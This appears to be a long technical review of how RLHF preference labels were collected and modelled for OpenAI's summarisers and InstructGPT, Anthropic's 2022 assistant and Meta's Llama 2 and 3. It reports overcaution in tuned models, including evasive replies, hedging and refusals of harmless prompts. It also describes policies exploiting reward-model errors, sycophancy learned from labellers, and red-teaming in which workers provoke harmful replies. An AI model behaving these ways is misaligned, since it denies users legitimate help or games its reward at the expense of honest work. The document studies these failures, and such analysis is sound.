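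Labellers preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times larger and about 70% for the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model. Labellers gave 45% of the larger tuned model's summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human summaries. Unlike the GPT-2 summarisers that labellers liked best, this model did not rely on copying.

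In 2024, Hugging Face and academic partners used Pythia models to openly reproduce the finding that quality improved with model size. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so their results confirm the general pattern but not the human preference rates.

It is impossible to determine how much of this success came from the new labelling protocol, because the new project also used larger models and changed the PPO setup. OpenAI also introduced batches and closer supervision of labellers at the same time. Separating their effects would need at least two more runs, one with batches but the old quality control, and one with continuous collection but well-trained labellers.

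Starting from an SFT model probably explains some of the difference too. In the GPT-2 experiments, that change alone removed most of the copying, even with hurried labellers.

The comparison with the larger supervised model also does not show whether choosing between summaries was the best use of the labellers' time, because the supervised models learned from summaries by Reddit users rather than careful ones by trained labellers. Collecting the choices took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not spend as many again on high-quality demonstrations.

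### Longer summaries

The tuned models wrote longer summaries than people did, and labellers tended to prefer longer ones. To limit the problem, the team trained the supervised models only on human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left enough overlap in length to estimate how length affected the labellers' choices.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which amounts to a Bradley-Terry model with an extra term for length:

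$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + \lambda \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right).$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ are scores for the two sources, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the summaries, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly length affects the choice. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the two sources are equally good, a summary that is 20% longer would win about 55% of the time. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and estimates the preference without the effect of length.

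After correcting for length, labellers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human ones roughly 65% of the time, about 5 points less than before. Length explained about a third of the gap between the tuned model and the supervised model of the same size.

But the correction may remove real quality. A 45-token summary can include facts that don't fit into 30 tokens, and when labellers rated each quality separately, the tuned models had improved most in coverage of important information. The instructions ranked essence first and concision fifth, so a labeller who followed them would often have had good reason to choose the longer summary.

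The reward model, however, was more biased towards longer summaries than people were. The team asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When an edit made the summary longer, people and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model both preferred it about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time but the reward model only 63% to 66%, depending on which of two reported figures is right. PPO then trained the policy on scores that undervalued improvements that shortened a summary.

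### Optimising too hard against the reward model

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately tuned policies too far, using the same reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human ones. With a strong penalty, the policy stayed close to the SFT model and labellers liked its summaries more than before tuning. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further improvement, but the labellers' preference fell. With the weakest penalties, higher reward-model scores went with worse summaries.

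The most heavily optimised policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 14 and 18 for the final policies and 5.2 for best-of-512 selection. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28 and wanted to learn gymnastics, and the most heavily optimised policy's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The policy reused "stubbornly", "postponees" and "pls halp" in summaries of quite different posts. Its summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts, but they were poor.

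This experiment used the third generation of reward models, whose training data included samples from only one PPO policy, with a KL divergence of just 1.8 from its SFT model. The reward model therefore had to score text unlike anything the labellers had seen. The final batches added the 8,665 pairs in the table above, all from PPO policies tuned against this same reward model. Those pairs should have helped the next generation of reward models, but the paper doesn't repeat the PPO experiment with it, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

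The choice of prompts can also create errors in the reward model for a policy to exploit. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and the people posting often wanted advice. In one test, the team added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for the larger reward model. The same bias may explain the pleas for help in the over-optimised summaries.

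Over-optimisation also occurs with metrics that are not learned, such as ROUGE, which measures word overlap. When the team used best-of-N selection to maximise ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

### From summaries to customers' requests

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used human preferences to tune versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters. The reward model's training set contained 33,207 prompts. Customers typed about 26,600 of them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying its models, and labellers wrote the rest. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Others asked for ideas, answers to questions or a rewrite of existing text.

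Some prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so OpenAI screened its labellers for more than care and speed. Candidates from Upwork and Scale AI took four tests:

- They flagged toxic, sexual, violent or otherwise sensitive text, and the researchers checked how often they agreed with these decisions.
- They ranked responses to customers' prompts, again for comparison with the researchers.
- They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
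- They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and a score of 6 for the written responses. The final team had about 40 contractors. They first wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models then generated most of the responses for ranking, and PPO policies generated some of the others.

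For each prompt, a labeller saw between four and nine responses, rated each one from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The labeller then ranked all the responses, with ties allowed. The reward model's loss used only the ranking and excluded tied pairs.

Ranking nine responses takes much less reading than judging their 36 pairs separately, which would mean reading 72 responses, counting repeats. Without ties, the 33,207 prompts would yield between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many responses each prompt had.

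### Why 36 pairs are not 36 independent choices

These totals overstate the information in the dataset. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit, so 36 independent choices could carry 36 bits. But nine responses can be ranked in only 9! = 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most $\log_2 362{,}880 \approx 18.5$ bits.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Possible orders | Most bits a ranking can carry |
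|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 362,880 | 18.5 |

The difference arises because some pairs in a ranking follow from others. A labeller who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so a ranking can't be circular. Separate judgements of each pair can be. If three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0 and each pair is judged independently, about 13% of the sets of three judgements will be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse.

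One ranking mistake can also affect several pairs. If a labeller misreads the best of nine responses and ranks it last, all eight pairs that contain it will be wrong. Eight different labellers judging those pairs would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The researchers at first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated each as a separate training example. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs through the dataset, so one pass can update the reward model on the same text eight separate times, and reward models overfit quickly when training repeats the data.

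To fix this, the team kept all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model scores each response once, the program calculates the loss for every pair from those scores, and a single update uses their average:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses, $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form, and the sum runs over all pairs for the prompt. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as one with four. Processing a prompt's pairs together also saves computation, since the reward model processes nine responses instead of 36 separate pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy on held-out data, but don't give the size of the improvement.

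Keeping the pairs together prevents the repeated updates but does not make the pairs independent. An alternative is to model the whole ranking directly. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

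With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. With four responses, the first factor alone gives the loss that the GPT-2 team had used for picking the best of four. Lambert notes that Starling, an early family of open RLHF models, was trained with a loss based on the Plackett-Luce model.

Splitting a ranking into pairs is still a valid way to learn from it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves limits on the error both for splitting rankings and for using them whole, when the Plackett-Luce model is correct. In a simulation in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017), splitting rankings gave larger errors than using them whole. But the simulated rankings came from the model that the whole-ranking method assumes. Real labellers may not follow that model, so the advantage of whole rankings could be smaller with human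 data.

### Labellers who had no part in the training data

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. This figure includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so it overstates what the rankings contributed. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a supervised model of the same size, which is a better measure of the effect of preference tuning.

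The GPT-2 team had used the same pool of labellers for training and evaluation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors to help judge the finished models. These held-out labellers had produced no training data and had not taken the screening tests. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did, so the model had not just learned the preferences of the 40 training labellers.

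The held-out labellers also agreed with each other more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6% for the training labellers. (Chance agreement would be 50% if these figures refer to pairs, as seems likely.) This doesn't mean that screening was useless, because it also tested how people handled sensitive text. Agreement also depends heavily on how different the responses are, so the held-out group may have had easier comparisons.

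A separate experiment measured how much the reward model depended on particular labellers. The researchers divided the training labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was held out once. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group, so most of what the models learned applied to other labellers.

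Both tests cover a narrow range of people. The five groups had all passed the same screening, and even the held-out labellers came from the same vendors. The training labellers were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most comparisons also had only one labeller, so the dataset rarely shows where people would have disagreed.

### What the instructions rewarded

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT was overly cautious partly because they had instructed labellers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball. If labellers reward hedging on hard questions, the reward model may learn to score it highly on easy ones too.

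OpenAI also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but usually to reverse that order in the final evaluation. In the evaluation, they could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice.

Suppose a customer asks for a cruel joke about a colleague. A labeller following the training instructions could prefer the response with the sharper joke, but the same labeller might choose the refusal when following the evaluation instructions. The reward model was trained on the first standard, while the published win rates reflect the second. The win rates therefore don't measure how well the tuned model meets the standard it was trained on, and a model trained under the evaluation instructions might have scored higher.

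The researchers put helpfulness first during training because putting harmlessness first required decisions they weren't ready to make. The model would have to refuse some requests, and they feared it would also refuse innocent ones. They also expected different applications to need different limits. As trained, InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when that could cause harm, and when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced more of it than GPT-3 did.

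## Anthropic's assistant of 2022: choosing between two replies in a live chat

Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to a model and choose between two replies at every turn, whereas OpenAI's labellers mostly judged responses to prompts that other people had written. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which used models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) treats this paper and a follow-up as the main record of how Anthropic built the first version of Claude, because there is no other documentation. He also finds that developers have since stopped disclosing how they collect human feedback.

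### A choice at every turn

A crowdworker opened a chat window and wrote to the model, perhaps to ask a question or get help with an email. The screen then showed two replies, from one model or from two different ones. The worker marked the better reply on an eight-point scale that had no midpoint for a tie. The chat continued from the chosen reply.

A typical conversation contained about four such choices. Each became a separate preference pair, with the conversation up to that point as the prompt.

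A worker's early choices affect the prompts of later pairs. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies contain a mistake and that workers always notice. With one reply per turn, only 34% of conversations would get through three turns without a mistake ($0.7^3$). With two replies per turn, both contain a mistake just 9% of the time, so a worker who picks a reply without a mistake whenever there is one would get through three turns without a mistake in 75% of conversations ($0.91^3$). Most of the later pairs would then show how to continue a good conversation rather than how to recover from an error.

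The conversations used in training also differed from those used in testing. During PPO, the policy wrote a single reply at the end of a stored conversation, in which other models had written the earlier replies. When crowdworkers tested two tuned models against each other, those models wrote every reply in the chat. The reward model predicted more improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed, and Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the gap to this difference.

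### The person who asks also judges

In a live chat, whoever writes the next message has to read the replies first, so it is convenient for the same person to judge them. Lambert notes that collecting choices over several turns is not really practical unless the prompt writer can also be the labeller. The writer also knows what they wanted, so someone who asks for a short apology to a landlord can tell whether three sentences are short enough.

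But people who state an opinion in their message may prefer the reply that agrees with it. A model trained on such choices can learn sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. Lambert credits John Schulman, who led the development of PPO, with asking whether the two roles should be separate, and considers the question still open.

Someone who asks a factual question may be unable to check the answer. Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to check facts, but its researchers didn't expect much checking. Workers often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work. In one test, the reward model scored a fluent account of US presidential elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the unfamiliar style may have contributed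 to the error.

### Workers chosen for their writing

Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and also hired through Upwork. About 20 MTurk workers had produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also be good judges of the replies.

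The regular group grew to about 30 people, roughly half from each site, but MTurk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of its comparisons. MTurk paid them by the task, which encouraged quick conversations. OpenAI's summarisation team had instead paid by the hour and screened labellers for agreement with the researchers.

Anthropic measured agreement between researchers and workers only afterwards. They made the same choice on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. For OpenAI's summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had measured 77% agreement on pairs from one supervised model and estimated 73% across the whole training set. Some of the difference may come from the task, since a chat can be about anything. The reward model was also several points less accurate on the 320 pairs than on the full test set, so those pairs may have been unusually hard.

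The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers' choices. A single choice reflects one person's tastes and lapses of attention, but a reward model learns from many thousands of choices, which averages out much of this noise.

The researchers had also tried having workers review each other's conversations, but found agreement a poor guide to quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, the replies became harder to compare, so workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. Dismissing people with low scores would have removed some of those who asked the hardest questions. The models also changed often, so it was hard to hold workers to a fixed set of correct answers.

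There is little evidence for the guess that good writers are good judges. The researchers' impressions of workers' conversations matched poorly with the same workers' performance as reviewers. The review scores were noisy, so this doesn't refute the guess, but it doesn't support selecting judges by their writing.

### Dropping the weakest preferences

Anthropic discarded every comparison in which the worker marked the weakest preference for either reply. It trained the reward model on the rest as binary choices, so a moderate preference counted as much as the strongest.

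Workers were instructed to use the middle of the scale when two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. If both replies wrongly gave the Earth's shadow as the cause of the moon's phases, a worker following these instructions would mark a weak preference. The pair would then be left out of the reward model's training data, whereas the basic protocol would keep it.

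The rule probably also discards useful information, since Stiennon and colleagues had found that low-confidence labels still improved their reward model. Anthropic applied the same filter to its test data, so the accuracy figures are higher than they would be on a test set that included near-ties.

### Three sources of replies

Anthropic began with context distillation instead of supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses. Its researchers placed example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in front of other text and recorded the probabilities that the 52-billion-parameter model gave to each next token. They then trained the model to give the same probabilities without the examples. The resulting model was the reference model and wrote the first replies.

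| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-N samples, usually from 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Models retrained about weekly | 22,000 | none | 67% |

In red-teaming, workers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. For the helpfulness comparisons, they asked for ordinary assistance.

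For the best-of-16 samples, the initial model wrote 16 replies, and a reward model trained on the first set of comparisons selected from them. In the red-teaming version, the worker saw the two replies that the reward model scored as least harmful (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*).

For the last source, Anthropic put policies tuned with PPO into the chat window and trained a new reward model and a new policy roughly every week for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues call this "iterated online" training, although they collected the data in small, frequent batches. Because PPO makes a policy's replies less varied, the team often deployed several versions at once.

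The KL penalty did little to keep the policy near the reference model. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was under 0.1 points of reward. To test how far they could trust the reward model at high scores, the researchers took the comparisons made before the weekly retraining, split them in half and trained a reward model on each half. They tuned a policy against one model and checked that model's scores with the other. The two models' scores matched for about the first 150,000 PPO samples. After that, the model used for tuning gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting the tuning model's errors. The researchers blamed a shortage of high-scoring replies in the data. The retrained models could supply such replies.

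### Why better replies are harder to tell apart

The final reward model was trained on data from all three sources, yet its accuracy fell from 74% on replies from the initial model to 67% on replies from the retrained ones. Over the same sequence, the scores it gave the replies rose.

When both replies are good, their scores tend to be close. A perfect reward model would reach 74% accuracy on a test set where the scores in every pair differed by 1.05, and 67% where they differed by 0.71. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the reward model scores individual replies as well as before. Best-of-16 selection narrows the difference further. If scores follow a bell curve, the top two of 16 samples are on average less than half as far apart as two random samples.

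Good replies also tend to differ in subtler ways. Anyone can see that a rambling reply is worse than a clear one, but spotting a wrong date in one of two clear replies takes some knowledge. Finally, very good replies are rare in the data, so the reward model has few examples to learn from.

In a separate test, Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They acknowledge that this result combines all three effects, so it doesn't show which matters most.

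### The same number of comparisons from different sources

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on all three sources to one trained without the weekly updates. But the preferred model also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Anthropic ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter models to remove these differences.

The researchers trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first used only comparisons between replies from the initial model, and the second used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then tuned a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers compared versions of the two policies from different points in training and clearly preferred the policy tuned against the mixed-data reward model.

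The result rules out dataset size and training settings as explanations. But the sources differed in more than the quality of the replies.

- **Labellers.** The group of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. The later labels may have been more accurate whichever model wrote the replies.
- **Subjects.** Partway through, Anthropic suggested new kinds of request to the workers, such as rewriting a text in another style or answering questions about a long document. It also discouraged repetition, which may have led experienced workers to more unusual subjects. Each policy practised on prompts from its own set of comparisons, along with some written by a model, so the two policies had different practice prompts as well as different reward models.
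- **Edited replies.** While Anthropic was collecting the last source, Upwork workers could rewrite a reply. The program then stored the edited version as better than the original. These pairs made up less than 10% of that source, or under 4% of the mix, so they are unlikely to explain much.

The mix contained both best-of-16 samples and replies from retrained models, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also had only one training run per dataset, and the GPT-2 experiments showed how much two runs can differ by chance.

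A cleaner test would have the same workers label replies from the old and new models to the same messages in the same weeks. This is hard to arrange in a live chat because what a worker writes next depends on the previous reply. Still, the result fits the GPT-2 team's finding that labels on updated samples helped with summaries, and using replies from the newer models probably explains at least part of the result.

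### Choosing the more harmful reply

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data separately, as Meta later did for Llama 2. It told red-teamers to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and to choose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. Ganguli and colleagues explain that workers chose between two replies because this gave them twice as many chances to catch harmful behaviour and produced labelled pairs for training. Anthropic trained the reward model on these labels in reverse, so it gave the less harmful reply the higher score.

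Workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings with the original workers'. On a success-or-failure scale, Fleiss's kappa was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Reversing the label on a single pair loses no information, because if A is more harmful then B is less harmful. The damage came from continuing the chat from the more harmful reply. Suppose that 30% of a model's replies to an attack are harmful, so that both replies in a pair are harmless 49% of the time ($0.7^2$). If the worker picks a harmful reply whenever there is one, only 24% of conversations contain no harmful reply after two turns ($0.49^2$), and only 12% after three.

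For example, a worker asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. One reply gives instructions and the other says "I can't answer that." The worker picks the instructions and asks for more detail. From then on, both replies continue a conversation in which the assistant has already agreed to help, so neither is likely to explain the problem and suggest asking the neighbour for the password. According to Bai and colleagues, models could learn from the data what to avoid, but after the first turn it contained no sophisticated answers to harmful requests.

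Asking workers to pick the more harmful reply may have made this worse. If one reply is a curt refusal and the other a thoughtful one, a worker has little reason to pick either. The worker would probably mark the weakest preference, and Anthropic would then discard the comparison.

Early tuned policies became evasive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Even a later model answered "How do we get rid of homeless people?" by saying that it didn't understand. A policy can score well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising harmful requests and refusing them, which is easier to learn than being helpful. In one run, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range for helpfulness.

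Evasiveness had a cause besides PPO. Ganguli and colleagues found that the best-of-16 models were the hardest to attack, but that they tended to be harmless by being evasive. These models had no PPO training and used the reward model only to select from the initial model's replies, so the reward model itself must have favoured evasion.

The two kinds of data also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on red-teaming comparisons, and vice versa. Larger reward models were better at learning both from a mixture. Anthropic reduced the assistant's evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during PPO, but this did not supply the missing examples.

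### Asking for the best reply instead

Bai and colleagues proposed that red-teamers choose the best reply. The data could then teach a model to act as what they call a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it.

In early trials, some workers were confused because they had to write messages that would provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful reply, which worked against their own attack. The researchers reported that this confusion often led to errors in the data, and concluded that they needed clearer instructions. Another solution would be to have one person attack the model and another choose the best reply, but each conversation would then need two people.

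Later that year, Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with choices made by an AI judge. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes the earlier assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers having rewarded it. A model now wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and the judge chose the better one according to a short written principle. The team kept human labels for helpfulness. It also changed the instructions for evaluating the finished models, telling crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

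Crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than the older kind at the same level of helpfulness. But the AI judge had chosen the better reply in each pair, while the red-teamers had chosen the more harmful one. The new evaluation instructions also penalised the evasiveness that the old labels had encouraged. The results in *Constitutional AI* therefore don't show that AI labels are better than human ones for this purpose. Showing this would require people to judge the same pairs by the same principles as the AI judge.

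## Llama 2 and Llama 3: weekly batches and graded preferences

Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistant. Labellers worked through 14 weekly batches and recorded how much better each chosen response was (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). Meta used this preference strength to train the reward model. A year later it kept most of the protocol for Llama 3 but stopped using preference strength in the loss.

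Meta first paid people to write example responses for supervised fine-tuning. It stopped at 27,540 examples, after a manual check of 180 showed that the fine-tuned model's samples were often as good as the human-written responses. The researchers argue that a model trained on such examples imitates the worst writers along with the best, and that people differ less when they compare two responses than when they write them. They moved most of the labelling effort to comparisons.

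### Two versions of the model and four grades

A labeller wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from Llama 2-Chat, the tuned model. To make the responses more diverse, the researchers sampled them from different versions of the model and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Two samples from a single tuned model can be nearly identical, especially on factual questions. Meta found that as tuning progressed, the model increasingly gave the same answer to such questions even at high temperatures.

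Labellers had to pick one response, and then graded it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta preferred pairs to rankings because pairs allowed it to collect more varied prompts. A labeller who reads 72 responses can compare two responses to each of 36 prompts, or rank nine responses to each of eight prompts. The rankings can carry up to 148 bits of information, compared with 36 bits for the pairs if the labeller only chooses the better response. Adding four grades of preference gives each choice eight possible outcomes, or three bits, which raises the limit for the pairs to 108 bits. Touvron and colleagues didn't test rankings and left the alternatives to future work.

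Outside vendors supplied the labellers, and Meta tested candidates on grammar, reading, writing and judgement. One test had 31 questions in which candidates graded and ranked responses, and they had to agree with Meta's own team on more than 26. Labellers began with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones as the model improved.

### Separate instructions for safety

Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under separate guidelines. For safety, labellers wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe response, using tactics such as role play, false premises or misspelling. They then picked the safest response, whereas Anthropic's red-teamers had picked the most harmful one. Meta's guidelines also said that a good answer to a dangerous request should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks and then offer further information if possible. This gave labellers grounds to prefer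 a thoughtful answer to a bare refusal.

Each safety comparison also had a label for whether the responses were safe.

| Safety of the two responses | Share of the safety data | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

Meta left out pairs in which the labeller had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it assumed people would prefer the safer response.

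Comparisons alone cannot establish which score separates safe responses from unsafe ones, because only differences between scores matter under the Bradley-Terry model. In the 35% of pairs where both responses were unsafe, the ordinary loss still raises the score of one relative to the other. Meta used the extra safety label in an added loss term that trained the reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. At a fixed threshold, the share of unsafe responses that the model identified rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy at predicting labellers' choices rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

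Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. During PPO, the policy received the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or if the response's safety score fell below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score.

In another experiment, the researchers kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and raised the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000 in steps. Safety scores improved greatly and the average helpfulness score stayed level, though both scores came from Meta's own reward models. The model also refused more harmless requests. It still refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

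### New labels before each round of tuning

Meta produced five successive versions of the tuned model. Before each new round of tuning, it collected labels on samples from the latest version, because a reward model trained on older samples can quickly lose accuracy on newer ones. The GPT-2 team had described this distribution shift. Labellers also saw samples from the previous version, so their choices showed whether the new version was better without extra labelling.

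For most of the project, the labels influenced the policy through best-of-N selection, with Meta fine-tuning on the best samples from the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta used PPO only late on. Fresh samples kept the reward model accurate, but the third version of the policy, which learned only from the second version's samples, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem.

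As the model improved, labellers found the responses harder to tell apart. The share of comparisons given the weakest grade rose sharply over the 14 batches, and the share marked "significantly better" fell. Later batches were larger, with the last three supplying 45% of all comparisons. The reward model's accuracy kept rising as data accumulated and had not levelled off by the end.

Human raters compared the largest Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, none of which involved coding or reasoning. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Meta did not train a comparison model on labels collected in a single round, so the result doesn't show how much the weekly schedule contributed.

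### What the grades reveal about the reward model

Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as test data and measured reward-model accuracy separately for each preference grade. The last column below gives the score difference at which a perfect reward model would have the same accuracy under Bradley-Terry.

| Labeller's grade | Accuracy of the helpfulness reward model | Equivalent score difference |
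|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 |
| All helpfulness comparisons | 63.2% | 0.54 |

The grades are informative, since the reward model identified the preferred response much more accurately when the preference was strong. On the weakest grade, it did little better than chance. According to the paper, annotators also agreed more often when the responses were more distinct.

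The overall accuracy of 63.2% depends heavily on the mix of grades in the test set. Equal numbers of each grade would have given 66%, so Meta's test set must have had more comparisons with the weaker grades. GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's labels, scored 58.6% on the same comparisons.

Touvron and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the tuned model. This is plausible early on, when tuning mainly has to remove bad responses. Later, the reward model has to pick the best of many good samples, which mostly means telling similar ones apart.

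### Adding a margin to the loss

Earlier projects had recorded preference strength and then trained only on the direction of the choice. Meta put the strength into the helpfulness reward model's loss as a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one. Without a margin, the loss is 0.13. A margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.31, the same as for a 1-point difference with no margin. The gradient pushing the two scores apart also more than doubles, from 0.12 to 0.27. Strongly preferred responses get a larger margin, so they need a bigger lead before the loss becomes small.

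Meta compared two sets of margins with the ordinary loss.

| Grade | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
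| All | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The small margin raised overall accuracy by half a percentage point. The large one helped slightly more on clear preferences but did worse than no margin on near-ties. The differences are small, and the paper gives no error estimates. It also doesn't compare policies tuned with and without the margin, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would have noticed a difference.

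As a side effect, the margin pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and the large margin pushed them further. Suppose labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and always call their choice significantly better. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1 higher than B's, which is the difference that Bradley-Terry assigns to a 73% preference. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a difference of 1.65, and with a margin of 3, at 3.54. Under Bradley-Terry, those differences would mean that labellers choose A 84% and 97% of the time, although they still choose it 73% of the time.

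Exaggerated scores can affect tuning because the policy's objective balances reward against the KL penalty. Doubling every score difference has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, the strength of the penalty. Meta standardised the scores before using them in PPO, which corrects their overall spread but does not undo a split into two clusters. Touvron and colleagues suggest more work on calibrating rewards, since PPO can be sensitive to changes in the score distribution.

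### What Llama 3 kept and what it dropped

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's next project. At each turn of a conversation, labellers again compared responses from two different models and chose one of four grades for the strength of their preference. Meta ran six rounds of tuning and collected new labels in each. It also trained specialist models for code and for languages other than English, and used them to collect better labels in those areas. General English still made up 82% of the comparisons, with 7% for coding, 6% for reasoning and tool use, and 5% for other languages.

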